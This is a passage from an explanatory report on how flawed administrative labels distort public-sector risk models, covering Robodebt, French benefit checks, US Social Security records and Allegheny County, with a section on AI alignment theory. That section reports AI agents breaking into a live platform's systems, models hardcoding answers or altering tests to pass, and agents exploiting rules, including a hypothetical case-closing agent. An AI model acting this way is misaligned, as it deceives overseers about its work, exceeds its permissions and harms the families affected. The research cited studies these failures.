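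Inflation can also make a model look better than it is. CNAF counts a check as successful if it finds at least €600, not adjusted for inflation, so the old model's success rate could rise over the years without any improvement in its predictions. Comparing two models over the same months avoids this problem. CNAF's *Séance du comité d’éthique sur les usages des données* (2025) reports that in tests between April and July 2025, the new model did better than the old one on both the share of files with a long, large overpayment and the average amount. But for most benefits and groups of people, the two models selected similar proportions. CNAF thinks this is because the basic structure of the benefits has changed little. The old model's age therefore seems to have made it somewhat less accurate without greatly changing who faced checks.

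The agency now accounts for the automatic forms by running two models. Inspectors look back over 24 months, and in most of France one model covers the months before March 2025 and the other covers the months since. In January 2026, the first model covered 14 of those months and the second covered 10. A household scoring 0.6 on the first and 0.3 on the second would get a combined score of (14 × 0.6 + 10 × 0.3)/24, or 0.475. The first model's share shrinks each month and reaches zero in March 2027.

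This is a sensible way to handle a change in the rules, but the second model depends on assumptions about which mistakes the automatic forms will prevent. CNAF built both models from files covering October 2021 to March 2023, before anyone had such a form. Members of the ethics committee questioned the claim that the forms would remove all errors in the income data they draw on, and the agency conceded that some information arrives late.

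### A year's income divided by 26

Australia's Robodebt scheme used a fixed rule, not a trained model. It compared two databases with different units of time and demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people who had received benefits. The tax office had each person's income for a whole year, or for the period the employer had stated. The welfare agency needed income by the fortnight, because each payment legally depends on what the person earned in that fortnight.

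If someone didn't explain a difference between the two databases, the system divided the employer's figure evenly across the fortnights. Suppose a student earns $13,000 in a summer job, then claims a benefit during term and correctly reports that she is earning nothing:

| | Actual earnings per fortnight | Averaged earnings per fortnight |
|---|---|---|
| 10 fortnights of summer work | $1,300 | $500 |
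| 16 fortnights of study on a benefit | $0 | $500 |

Under a simplified benefit rule, each dollar she earns above $150 a fortnight reduces her payment by 50 cents. The system would calculate that she was overpaid $175 in each of the 16 fortnights and would claim back $2,800. A 10% penalty would bring the demand to $3,080, although she owes nothing.

Her debt depends on the dates her employer gave. If the employer gave the exact dates of the summer job, the system would spread the $13,000 over those ten fortnights and find no overpayment. But employers could give the whole financial year instead, which hardly mattered for the annual tax return they were completing. The system also sometimes failed to match different versions of an employer's name and counted the same earnings twice.

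Averaging works only if people earn the same amount every fortnight. Whiteford (2021), in *Debt by design*, reports that in 2018 about a quarter of all Australian employees and 51% of casual workers had pay that varied from one pay period to the next. The benefit rules had encouraged claimants to take this kind of work since the 1980s. In the court case that ended the practice, the agency had demanded just over $3,200 from a former student, but the debt fell to $1.48 when it finally asked her employers for details.

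The agency had compared the same databases for years, but staff had treated a difference as a reason to look into a case. They examined about 20,000 files a year and asked employers for details when necessary. Robodebt turned the difference into a debt unless the person could disprove it, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings (2023)*, which reproduces the official inquiry's overview, gives the agency's own count of 99,404 people with debts based on averaging by late January 2017, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system. In pilots two years earlier, only about 40% of people had made contact, so the agency could have expected averaging to decide most cases.

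The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) recounts the Royal Commission's conclusion that the scheme did not calculate income by the method in the Social Security Act, often produced inaccurate results and caused people distress. Under a 2020 settlement, the government agreed to refund $721 million to 373,000 people, cancel another $398 million of debts and pay $112 million in compensation.

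If an agency later trained a model to predict overpayment, using debts like these as the label, the model would learn to find people with irregular work. It might do so very accurately, because the same arithmetic would have produced everyone's label.

### Nineteen million people with no date of death

The US Social Security Administration keeps a record of everyone it has issued a Social Security number, with a field for the date of death. In February 2025, President Donald Trump and Elon Musk, who was then leading the government's cost-cutting drive, cited millions of impossibly old people in these records as a sign that the agency was paying benefits to the dead. The agency's acting head replied that the figures counted people with no recorded date of death, who "are not necessarily receiving benefits" (Social Security Administration's *Statement from Lee Dudek, Acting Commissioner, about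 Commitment to Agency Transparency* (2025)).

The agency's auditors had already investigated the problem twice. *Numberholders Age 100 or Older Who Did Not Have Death Information* (SSA Office of the Inspector General, 2023) found that 18.9 million people born in 1920 or earlier had no death information in the main file. The Census Bureau estimated that the country had about 86,000 residents aged 100 or over. An analyst who coded every blank as "alive" would have been wrong about more than 99% of these people.

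Only about 44,000 of the 18.9 million were receiving payments, and many of those were presumably real centenarians. Around 98% of the total had no payments and no reported earnings in the past 50 years. Good Morning America reported that the agency also stops payments automatically at age 115. The agency does sometimes pay people after they have died, but on a much smaller scale. PolitiFact cites an audit that found $298 million in such payments to about 24,000 beneficiaries between 1998 and 2019.

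Fortune (2025) attributed part of the confusion to COBOL, an old programming language, saying that missing birth dates can default to a reference date more than 150 years ago. That can't explain all the blanks, because 7.9 million of the people had birth years from 1900 to 1920. The inspector general thinks most of them died decades ago, before electronic death reporting, so the agency never received or recorded their deaths. In some cases it recorded the death in a different file. One man born in 1895 died in 1956, and the agency paid his widow survivor's benefits until she died in 1973. It noted his death in the payment record but not in the main file.

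The missing death dates did little harm to the Social Security Administration's own work. The agency collects death dates to run its programmes, not to count every death in the country. In 2015 it estimated that adding presumed deaths to old records would cost between $5.5 million and $9.7 million, and it decided not to add them. But other federal agencies and banks use its death data to detect fraud, and they can't tell that a person has died if the death date is missing. From 2016 to 2020, employers and workers reported about $8.5 billion in earnings under 139,211 Social Security numbers that belonged to people aged 100 or older.

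By May 2025, officials had marked as dead about 12.3 million people whose listed age was 120 or older, according to NTD's *DOGE Says It Completed ‘Major Cleanup’ of Social Security Records* (2025). This removed the least plausible ages, but it didn't cover the 5.6 million people in the inspector general's count who were born between 1907 and 1920. It also gave "deceased" a second meaning. The term used to mean that somebody had reported a death, but for these records it may mean only that the person would be too old to be alive.

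The agency handles another kind of missing data more carefully. According to the Social Security Administration's *Social Security Addressing Aged Records* (2025), when a pension recipient aged 90 or over hasn't used Medicare, the public health insurance for older people, for three years, staff try to interview them to check that they are still alive. Staff stop the payments only if they find that the person has died.

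### When a zero meant a failed query

In Allegheny County, the screening tool's own software created some blanks. For part of the period after the tool's launch in August 2016, its live database queries wrongly returned zeros for some fields. If a mother had three earlier referrals, the tool might receive a zero and score her as if she had none. The developers had trained the model on histories extracted later, in which a zero usually meant nothing had happened.

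De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with those that screeners had seen up to December 2017. Most were the same or close. Some differences had an ordinary cause, since investigators may identify a different adult as the suspected abuser as a case develops. But other scores that screeners had seen were far too low, and they often investigated those families anyway.

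Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, screeners chose to investigate almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, and about 30% of the rest. When the correct score was high enough that turning the call away required a supervisor's approval, the rate of investigation hardly depended on the displayed score, even when that score was more than 12 points too low.

Screeners were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all calls the tool flagged for investigation, and 57% of those it flagged by mistake. Below the top scores, an inflated score made little clear difference to their decisions.

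The screeners could still open the county's data system, where the mother's three referrals appeared correctly. They had also spent years making these decisions without a score. The tool didn't display the values behind its score. De-Arteaga and colleagues think showing those values might have exposed the fault, but might also have led screeners to trust the display and stop looking up the history themselves.

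These results are good evidence that experienced staff can compensate for a faulty input. They are weaker evidence about whether the staff found the children in most danger, because even the "correct" score predicts what the child welfare system will do. Investigators opened a case for more than half of the families with underestimated scores between 11 and 15, compared with 15% of the other families in that range, but opening a case is also the agency's own decision.

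Robodebt had no comparable safeguard. To save money, its designers tried to remove staff from the process, and they deliberately left the compliance team's phone number off the letters.

### Why these faults last

Some people in the Australian government knew about the mismatch before Robodebt began. In late 2014, lawyers at the social services department warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to the Cabinet the following March did not mention averaging and falsely said that the way the government assessed income would not change. In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two senior officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled the social services department while the proposal was being prepared, and the other had done the same to the national ombudsman in 2017. The Commission cleared four other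 people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it.

More often, nobody has written down what a field means or why someone changed it. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Beneficiaries Incorrectly Recorded as Deceased* (2026) examined the opposite of a missing death date, where the agency had marked living people as dead. Such mistakes can lead banks to close people's accounts. Auditors sampled 175 of the 24,219 beneficiaries with at least one such record from 2020 to 2024. In 78 cases, staff had corrected the record without documenting why, although the rules required it. The agency therefore can't tell how many of the mistakes came from its own typing errors and how many from false reports. Staff had usually followed instructions that didn't direct them to a separate set explaining what to document.

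The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies document the assumptions and data sources behind plans to recover money from claimants, along with every step of their data-matching programmes. These documents would help later analysts as well as inquiries. Allegheny's developers could have kept more of their behavioural health fields if somebody had recorded how the old diagnostic categories corresponded to the new ones.

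Without documentation, an agency depends on its staff's memories. A clerk may know that a code meant something else before 2014, but that knowledge can be lost when the clerk retires. The screeners in Allegheny could work around bad scores partly because they had learned the job before the tool arrived. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well.

Outside suppliers can make this problem worse. Suppose one company provides case-management software to 40 counties and another built the risk model. The first company splits a code in two because one county asked for it. Unless a contract requires it to warn the second company, the model will keep counting only cases with the old code, and the count will fall every month. County officials may read this as a fall in risk.

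Tests on held-back records miss these faults, as they miss other faulty labels. A model trained on the hierarchy-rule totals would rank the two burglary districts wrongly and still pass these tests. Allegheny's false zeros couldn't have shown up in a test on past files either, because they appeared only when the tool began querying the live database.

The test itself can also be flawed. The developers reported an AUC of about 0.77 to 0.78 for the tool's first version. No child was in both the training set and the test set, but members of the same family could be split between them. The model could therefore learn from a boy's records and then be tested on his sister, who had the same parents and often a similar outcome. Vaithianathan and colleagues later acknowledged that this had made the tool look more accurate than it was. For the second version, they kept all the children named in a referral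 in the same set.

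## What alignment theory says about inherited objectives

Allegheny County's developers fixed their leaky test, but even a perfect test would only have shown how well the tool predicted placements. AI alignment research studies systems that pursue the objective their designers gave them instead of the one the designers intended. In a standard example, OpenAI trained a program to score points in a boat-racing video game, and it learned to circle the same few targets without ever finishing the race.

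Much of the theory concerns reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a number called its reward. A label column has a similar role in training a risk model, but the comparison fits some parts of the theory better than others.

### Four ways a measure can fail

Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down when people try to use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, and public records contain examples of each.

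Regressional Goodhart happens whenever a measure contains noise. If a police force patrols the ten map squares that had the most burglaries last month, some of those squares have many burglaries every month and others just had a bad month. The ten will probably have fewer burglaries next month even if the patrols do nothing. *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests this is the easiest kind of Goodhart to beat, using Bayesian statistics. If half the variation between squares is luck and the average is 10 burglaries, the best estimate of the usual monthly count for a square that had 20 is 15.

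In extremal Goodhart, a relationship that holds for ordinary cases fails for extreme ones. Someone listed as 70 in US Social Security records with no date of death is usually alive, but more than 99% of people listed as over 100 with no date of death are dead. If a program looked for the country's oldest residents by picking the highest listed ages, almost everyone it picked would be dead.

Causal Goodhart arises when an agency's own actions change the link between the measure and the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of someone who uses wind-speed data to decide where to build windmills, which then slow the wind. Patrols can distort crime records in both directions, by discovering more drug offences and by preventing burglaries that victims would have reported.

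In adversarial Goodhart, other people respond to the measure with aims of their own, as when police recode cases to raise a clearance rate.

Differences in recording rates don't fit neatly into any of these groups. In the earlier example, an agency recorded 30% of neglect cases in area A and 60% in area B, so its records ranked the areas wrongly before anyone acted on them. Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as the collapse of a relationship caused by optimisation, but here there was no good relationship to begin with. The closest match is a subcase they call an ignored additional cause, where a measure depends partly on something unrelated to the goal. An agency that blamed Goodhart's law might rely less on the score, which would weaken a feedback loop between patrols and crime records but leave the two areas in the wrong order.

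### When optimising a proxy harms the goal

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write a measure M as the goal G plus an error ξ:

M = G + ξ

Selecting more strictly for high values of M eventually stops improving the goal under a weak Goodhart's law, and harms it under a strong one. Which one applies depends on how common very large errors are.

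If the errors follow a bell curve, huge ones are so rare that the cases with the highest M still tend to have a high G. But under a power law, huge errors are common enough to fill the top of the ranking by M. For example, if a tax office ranks returns by the amount of tax that seems to be missing, a typing error that turns $2,000 into $2,000,000 puts an honest taxpayer above nearly every real evader.

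El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough limit on how selective to be when errors follow a power law and the goal has a fixed maximum. If ρ is the correlation between the measure and the goal, selecting a smaller share of cases than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. The limit is about the top half of cases at a correlation of 0.9 and the top 14% at 0.99. Selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. Rotterdam investigated about 1,000 of its 30,000 welfare recipients a year, which by this rule would require a correlation above 0.999.

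But the rule doesn't apply to Rotterdam's model, which predicted a yes-or-no outcome. The true and predicted rates both lie between 0 and 1, so the error can't exceed 1 or follow a power law. The warning is more relevant to labels measured in money, such as healthcare costs or unpaid tax. Predicting dollars had clear advantages in the simulations of IRS audits, but it also makes a model more vulnerable to a few very large errors in the data.

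El-Mhamdi and Hoang mostly assume that the error is unrelated to the goal, which is often untrue of public records. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop this assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. They prove that when the goal and the error both follow bell curves, selecting the highest values of M still raises the goal, as long as the goal varies more than the error.

The two areas show what can happen when that condition fails. Area A has a true rate of 10% and a recorded rate of 3.0%, an error of −7 percentage points. Area B has a true rate of 6% and a recorded rate of 3.6%, an error of −2.4 points. Area B has less neglect but a higher recorded rate, because the 4.6-point difference in errors more than offsets the 4-point difference in true rates. Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a worse case, in which huge errors are common and tend to occur where the goal is low. Selecting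 more strictly on M then pushes the goal towards its minimum.

A test on old data may not reveal any of this. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated 100,000 versions of a program that recommends content, using a measure that underestimated how much the recommendations would change a user's tastes. The measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8 across the versions, but the version that did best on the measure scored only 986 on the goal, when the best available score was 56,539. An agency that compares risk models using last year's records faces a similar danger, because those records can't show how each model would change where police patrol or whom officials investigate.

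### What happens to the things left out

A model trained on a label that covers only one of an agency's aims can rank cases in the wrong order, a problem called omitted payoff bias. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows how the damage can grow as optimisation continues.

In one model from alignment theory, a person values several things and always prefers more of each, but limited resources restrict how much the person can have. The person gives a robot an objective that mentions only some of these things, and the robot improves its score on that objective as far as the resources allow.

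If the robot ever settles on a final state, everything its objective leaves out must be at its minimum. Otherwise, the robot could take a little from something left out, add it to something the objective includes, and get a higher score, so the state wouldn't be final.

Driving the omitted things to their minimum isn't always a disaster, because the minimum might be tolerable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the person's losses can be as large as you like under two further conditions: pushing the world far enough in any direction always leads to something impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted thing can fall low enough.

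For a small example, take a child welfare agency with 100 staff hours to divide between investigating reports and supporting families. Let the value of each activity be the square root of its hours, so that each extra hour adds less than the one before. The agency's objective counts only investigations:

| Hours investigating | Hours supporting families | Score on the objective | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
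| 36 | 64 | 6.0 | 14.0 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 64 | 36 | 8.0 | 14.0 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

The score rises with each row of the table, while the total value rises slightly and then falls by almost a third. A manager who stopped checking after the first change would conclude that the objective worked. The loss is limited here because hours can't fall below zero, whereas families' trust in the agency might keep getting worse.

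One remedy in the paper is to hold constant everything outside the objective. The agency would keep 64 hours for family support and try to make better use of only the other 36. Something similar may have helped in the Colorado trial, where teams with risk scores didn't carry out more investigations.

The other remedy is to update the objective regularly so that it favours whatever would benefit most from an extra hour. In the example, it would favour investigations until the split reaches 50:50, and the agency should then stop moving hours. But the agency would have to know how much good an hour of family support does, and if it had a reliable field for that, it could have included that field in the objective.

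People care about how an outcome came about as well as the outcome itself. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) calls rewards "consequentialist" if they depend only on the outcome. Most label columns likewise record only the outcome. For example, a foster placement gets the same code whether or not the parents had a fair hearing.

### Treating the label as evidence

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose that a robot should treat its stated objective as evidence of what the designer wants. In their example, an engineer called Alice builds a robot to reach a target quickly, preferring dirt paths to grass. She doesn't think of lava, so her objective doesn't mention it. A robot that took the objective literally might drive through lava. Their robot takes into account that Alice designed the objective for places without lava, where one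 that penalised lava would have worked just as well. It therefore doesn't take the omission as evidence that lava is safe, and goes around it.

The method rests on an assumption about how designers choose:

P(stated objective | true goal, setting) ∝ exp(β × V)

V is the average true value the robot would produce if it followed the stated objective in the setting the designer had in mind. β measures how well the designer chooses objectives. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true goal. In simulations, robots using this method entered lava much less often than robots that took the objective literally. The method did worse when a classifier had already sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. A code list can cause the same difficulty, since staff have to fit an unfamiliar case into one of the existing categories.

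To treat the choice of a database field as evidence of what it wants, an agency would need to know what else the analyst could have chosen. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) states that the method takes the set of possible objectives as known. Suppose a city is equally likely to want to find only deliberate fraud or any wrong payment. Its database has one column for deliberate fraud and another for all breaches, and the analyst picks the second. If an analyst looking for fraud would pick the second column 10% of the time, and one looking for any wrong payment would pick it 90% of the time, the probability that the city wants to find any wrong payment rises from 50% to 90%.

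Rotterdam had only one "yes fraud" column, which covered both. Any analyst would have used it regardless of the city's aim, so the choice is not evidence of what the city wanted, and the probability stays at 50%.

The agency would also need to know the setting. The person who designed the record field and the analyst who later used it as a label are usually different people, often working years apart. The designer's choices are evidence about what billing or court deadlines required. Only the analyst was trying to specify a goal, and the analyst's choice may mainly reflect which data were cheap, as at CarCorp.

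Several labels could provide more evidence about the true goal than one label. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) combines objectives that a designer wrote separately for different settings, and assumes that each depends only on the true goal and its own setting. Two columns from the same child welfare file would probably violate that assumption, because the same investigator may have influenced both.

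Even good estimates of what the agency wants don't settle how to act when those estimates are uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot acts cautiously, and in one version it tends to stay where it is. They acknowledge that this caution could also make it avoid a pot of gold. A child welfare agency has no safe option like staying still, because visiting a family and leaving it alone can both do harm.

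### A field as an incomplete contract

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a stated objective to a contract. A contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but it doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. People leave such gaps because they can't foresee everything, because drafting is expensive, because a court couldn't verify some of the terms, or because they expect to renegotiate later. The paper argues that objectives for AI are incomplete for similar reasons, and that this is normal and largely unavoidable.

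Incomplete contracts work because people fill in the gaps. If you pay someone to carry boxes across a room and a vase appears in the way, they will walk around it, even though the contract mentions only boxes. They know that breaking it would be wrong and could lose them money or damage their reputation. A robot rewarded for moving boxes lacks this knowledge unless somebody builds it in.

This part of alignment theory best describes what happened in Australia. Before Robodebt, the staff who investigated mismatches between tax and benefit records applied an unwritten rule that a mismatch isn't a debt until someone has checked it. The automated system still compared the records but didn't apply that rule.

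Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also draw on economic research about jobs with several tasks, only some of which are easy to measure. Teachers paid by test scores may spend less time on creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary can be better. By the same reasoning, an agency might make a risk score advisory to protect unrecorded parts of the work. An advisory score also has a drawback, since Allegheny's default investigations seem to have produced much of the reduction in its racial gap.

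### Where the comparison breaks down

Alignment researchers worry about reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, describes a serious case at OpenAI. AI agents in a cybersecurity test encountered tasks that were impossible as configured. They looked for workarounds instead of reporting the fault, and broke into a major AI platform's live systems.

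A logistic regression that predicts overpayments can't plan, try out actions or search for loopholes. It also can't resist correction, and Rotterdam could suspend its model. The cases in policing, welfare and courts therefore mostly lack the dangers of a clever system working against its operators.

Fitting a model to a label is a form of optimisation, but most of the pressure on people's lives comes from how the agency uses the scores. At France's family benefits agency, for example, inspectors worked from a list ranked from highest score to lowest. Managers could reduce the pressure by reordering the list, without retraining the model. They could also increase it without noticing, such as by raising a target for the number of successful checks.

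These two differences make public sector models easier to control than alignment theory suggests, but the origin of their labels makes the problem harder. Alice and the people who signed the contract for peas were at least trying to describe what they wanted. Nobody who designed the "foster care" code was trying to tell a computer which children were in danger, so methods that assume a designer's objective is nearly correct may rely too heavily on the code.

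### Would more capable models help?

A better prediction model can make a bad label more harmful. For example, adding location to the model for the two areas made it rank them in the wrong order. Unlike an ordinary prediction model, a language model might read the policy manual and detect that the label doesn't match the agency's aim.

Research on reward hacking suggests that understanding the task helps but isn't enough to prevent it. Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested language models from 2025 in simple grid games with a visible reward and a hidden measure of what the designers wanted (*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*). In a version of the boat race, GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth between two squares to collect points. A Qwen model designed for step-by-step reasoning worked out without being told that it should complete laps, and scored 48 on the hidden measure. Another Qwen model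 scored −9, and 22 after the researchers explained the goal.

When Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models directly on the visible reward, the gap between the visible and hidden scores widened. The models had already learned enough to find a rewarding strategy quickly, so they converged on it before finding a safer one.

Gomez tested whether more capable models would report a faulty objective if given a way. Eight leading models worked on nine programming problems whose automatic tests were defective. They cheated in 23.6% of attempts, by hardcoding answers or altering the tests. With a written policy against cheating and a tool for reporting problems, the rate fell to 5.3%, and six of the eight models stopped cheating. The policy alone reduced the rate to 9.7%, and the reporting tool alone to 15.0%. The models solved about as many problems as before, and almost all of their reports correctly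 identified a defect.

This is encouraging, but a programmer can demonstrate that a test rejects a correct answer, while no one can tell from a row marked "foster care" alone that a caseworker chose the code to close a file.

Evidence from public casework is also mixed. In *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) worked with a large Canadian child welfare agency that was concerned about keeping some families under supervision for too long. They used a language model to compare caseworkers' notes with the goals in each family's service plan, such as parents learning to resolve conflicts without aggression, rather than using the number of days a case stayed open, which would have been an obvious label. The model could help track progress towards these goals, but it missed developments that required a social worker's judgment,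 and staff most wanted help with those.

The service plan is a better starting point than a closing date because somebody wrote it to describe what should change for that family. The notes are still administrative records, however, so they give a model no information about visits that nobody recorded.

*Street-Level AI* (2025) found that language models prioritised homeless households in ways that were inconsistent with official vulnerability scoring systems. The official scores could be wrong, so this doesn't prove that the models chose the wrong households. But agencies can't assume that a language model has learned their priorities just because it can process their files.

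Giving a model more control would also bring back the danger that it exploits the rules, which a risk score can't do. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) trained language models in simulated systems of rules, and the models learned strategies that complied with the rules while defeating their purpose. Suppose an agency asks an AI agent to reduce the number of open cases and lets it send letters and set deadlines. The agent could learn that families who get a long form with a short deadline often don't reply, and that the rules then allow it to close their cases. An ordinary risk model trained on the same database could only predict which cases would close.

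## How to test whether a field measures what is intended

A model that predicts which cases will close is useful only if its users know what "closed" means. Before running any statistics, an auditor can learn a lot about that by finding out who fills in the field, when, what they gain or lose by the entry, which codes they can choose and what a blank means.

### Reading one field: "case closed"

English councils send data on every child in need to central government. The Department for Education's *Children in need census 2026 to 2027 guide* covers a closure date and a reason for closure, with separate rules for children who die or are adopted.

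The person who closes a case is often not the one who knows the family. In Lincolnshire County Council's *Case closure* procedure, a practice supervisor checks that the social worker has finished the agreed actions, then has five working days to complete the record. The *Case closure one page guide* (2020), used elsewhere, counts a case as closed from the date a team manager authorises the closure record. If a social worker last visits a family in March and the manager is on leave until mid-April, the case closes in April. A model trained to predict how long cases stay open would therefore partly predict how long managers take to authorise closure.

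Written procedures rarely mention incentives, so the auditor has to ask staff about them. A supervisor whose team has too many open cases has a reason to close some early. In Lincolnshire, a referral can't close until every service has an end date, so a social worker who wants a family to keep its support has a reason to delay the closure.

The code list has also changed. The Department for Education's *RFC 1187 code set changes for CIN census 2022 to 2023* added RC9 for cases closed after an assessment and referred to early help. Staff already had RC8 for cases closed after an assessment with no further action. If some staff had been using RC8 for both, the number of RC8 cases would have fallen that year without any change in the families. The department's *Children in need census 2024 to 2025 collect report specifications* (2023) treats both codes as meaning that the child was "assessed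 as not in need", although staff had referred the RC9 families to early help.

A blank closure reason often means that the case is still open. When a child on a protection plan moves in from another area, the Department for Education's *2026 to 2027 CIN Census Specification* requires a closure date and reason only if the case closed during the year. In the published statistics, "unknown" covers both cases where nobody knew the reason and cases closed after an assessment with no further action, according to the department's *Data set from Children in need*. An analyst who deleted the unknowns as missing data would also delete the records of children whom staff had assessed and decided not to help further.

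This kind of reading can rule out a bad label in an afternoon, but it can't establish whether the children in closed cases are safe.

### Tests borrowed from social science

Psychologists and political scientists have long had to measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or ideology. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) adapts their methods for predictive models.

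Their first test is test-retest reliability, which asks whether a measure gives the same answer twice when nothing has changed. Britain's Universal Credit system measured a claimant's monthly income over a period that began when the person claimed. Someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and £1,000 on 29 April could therefore appear to earn £2,000 a month. The developers could have found this fault by moving the start date a few days and recalculating. But a measure can be perfectly repeatable and still wrong, so Jacobs and Wallach also describe seven kinds of validity:

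| Validity | What the auditor asks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the values look plausible? | A respected teacher scores 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next |
| Content | Does the measure cover the whole idea and nothing else? | Arrest records omit most unsolved crimes and include false arrests |
| Convergent | Does it agree with measures already known to be good? | A teacher has a low score but excellent reviews from colleagues and parents |
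| Discriminant | Does it pick up something it shouldn't? | Healthcare costs reflect access to care as well as illness |
| Predictive | Does it predict related things that were not used to build it? | Allegheny's placement score also predicts injuries in hospital records |
| Hypothesis | Does it reproduce what researchers already know? | Income, used to measure social status, should show that people of low status have worse health |
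| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | Teachers judged on test scores teach to the test |

Checking face validity takes only common sense, but a bad measure can pass. Testing convergent validity means comparing the measure with a second one, which can have the same fault. Jacobs and Wallach warn that scores from COMPAS, a risk tool used in American courts, would probably agree with scores from other tools that also count arrests, and that this agreement would create a false sense of security.

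### Whether to build a model at all

Validity tests can also lead an agency to decide against a model. Coston and colleagues propose that the agency first ask whether it can turn the decision into a prediction problem using the data it has, and only then ask whether the model fits the values of the people affected and will keep working as conditions change. They put validity first because it is hard to judge whether a model is fair without knowing what it predicts.

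One proposal is a draft set of written questions for developers, managers, frontline staff and community members to answer together. A child welfare agency would first describe the decision, then say what it would most want to know about the future, such as whether a child will suffer harm or neglect in the next year. It would list the outcomes in its database and say for which families each one is likely to differ from the true answer. It would then justify each input field and describe how the families in the training data differ from those the model will score. In the proposal's hypothetical example, the training data run from 2015 to 2020, but in 2019 the state began to require sports coaches to report suspected abuse, so the later data include calls that nobody would have made before.

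Lastly, the agency would say what it expects to gain from the model. Coston and colleagues chose open questions because yes-or-no checklists tend to be written as if the model will go ahead. They had not yet tried the questions with agencies, and a team that wants a model could presumably write plausible answers to all of them.

### A test for predicting the wrong thing

Researchers have usually judged discriminant validity by comparing correlations, with no clear rule for how big a difference matters. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, turns it into a statistical test. The auditor chooses an outcome that the score is supposed to predict, such as re-arrest, and one that it isn't, such as being under 25. If L is the penalty for a wrong prediction and E means the average, the two hypotheses are:

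H₀: E[L(unintended)] ≤ E[L(intended)]

H₁: E[L(unintended)] > E[L(intended)]

The null hypothesis (H₀) is that the score predicts the unintended outcome at least as well as the intended one. Rejecting it requires strong evidence that the score predicts the intended outcome better.

The auditor first uses part of the data to convert the score into a separate probability for each outcome, a step called calibration. Suppose a score of 8 converts to a 60% chance of re-arrest and a 30% chance of being under 25, and police re-arrested a 40-year-old man with that score. With log loss, the penalty is −ln(0.6) = 0.51 for re-arrest and −ln(0.7) = 0.36 for age, so the score predicted his age group better than his re-arrest. The auditor calculates the difference between the two penalties for everyone in another part of the data, then uses a standard rank test to check whether the penalties for the unintended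 outcome are reliably larger. If there are several acceptable outcomes, the auditor ranks all the penalties for each person and checks whether the unintended outcome tends to have the largest.

Passing the test is evidence that the score does better on the intended outcome, but failing it is inconclusive because the sample may have been too small.

Coston tried the test on records of American law students. A simple model used admission test scores and college grades to predict whether a student's first-year grades would be above the median. The acceptable outcomes were first-year grades, overall grades and passing the bar exam. When gender was the fourth outcome, it was the worst predicted for 45.7% of students, and the model passed. When the fourth outcome was race, recorded as white or non-white, it was the best predicted for 91% of students, and the model failed, as did a second model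 trained to hide race.

COMPAS scores for defendants in Broward County, Florida, failed the test for age. They also narrowly failed for race, with a p-value of 0.0255 when the limit was 0.025. (The usual limit is 0.05, but Coston lowered it because there were two tests.)

Some of these failures are weaker evidence than they seem, because the comparison still depends partly on how common each outcome is. Coston says that calibration prevents this, but it can't do so completely. About 93% of the law students were white. A model that gave every student a 93% chance of being white and a 50% chance of above-median grades would have an average log loss of 0.25 for race and 0.69 for grades. It would fail the test for race even though it contained no information about individual students.

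The test was probably right to fail the first law school model, because the model's AUC was 0.89 for race and only 0.63 for first-year grades, and AUC doesn't depend on how common an outcome is. The second model's failure is more doubtful, since its predictions had a correlation of only 0.10 with race, compared with 0.39 for the first. The COMPAS result for age is doubtful too. Defendants under 25 were a minority, which makes age easier to predict when measured by loss, and the AUC was slightly higher for re-arrest (0.70) than for age (0.69). A fairer test would compare how much lower each loss is with the score than with a model that predicts the average rate for everyone.

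An agency could use a corrected version of this test to check whether a child welfare score predicts harm better than it predicts which families use public services. The agency would still need a good record of harm. A risk score for defendants could pass by predicting re-arrest better than it predicts age, even if re-arrest were a poor measure of offending. The COMPAS data also provide no information about defendants who stayed in jail.

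### Putting assumptions about recording into the model

An auditor who knows something about how cases get recorded can build that knowledge into a measurement model, like the one Mikhaeil and colleagues used to link crime to arrests. They also show what happens when the model's assumptions are wrong.

In their simulation, β is how much crime rises with the level of policing in a neighbourhood, γ is how strongly crime leads to arrests, and α is how much policing adds to arrests for the same amount of crime. Arrest records show only the total effect of neighbourhood on arrests, α + βγ.

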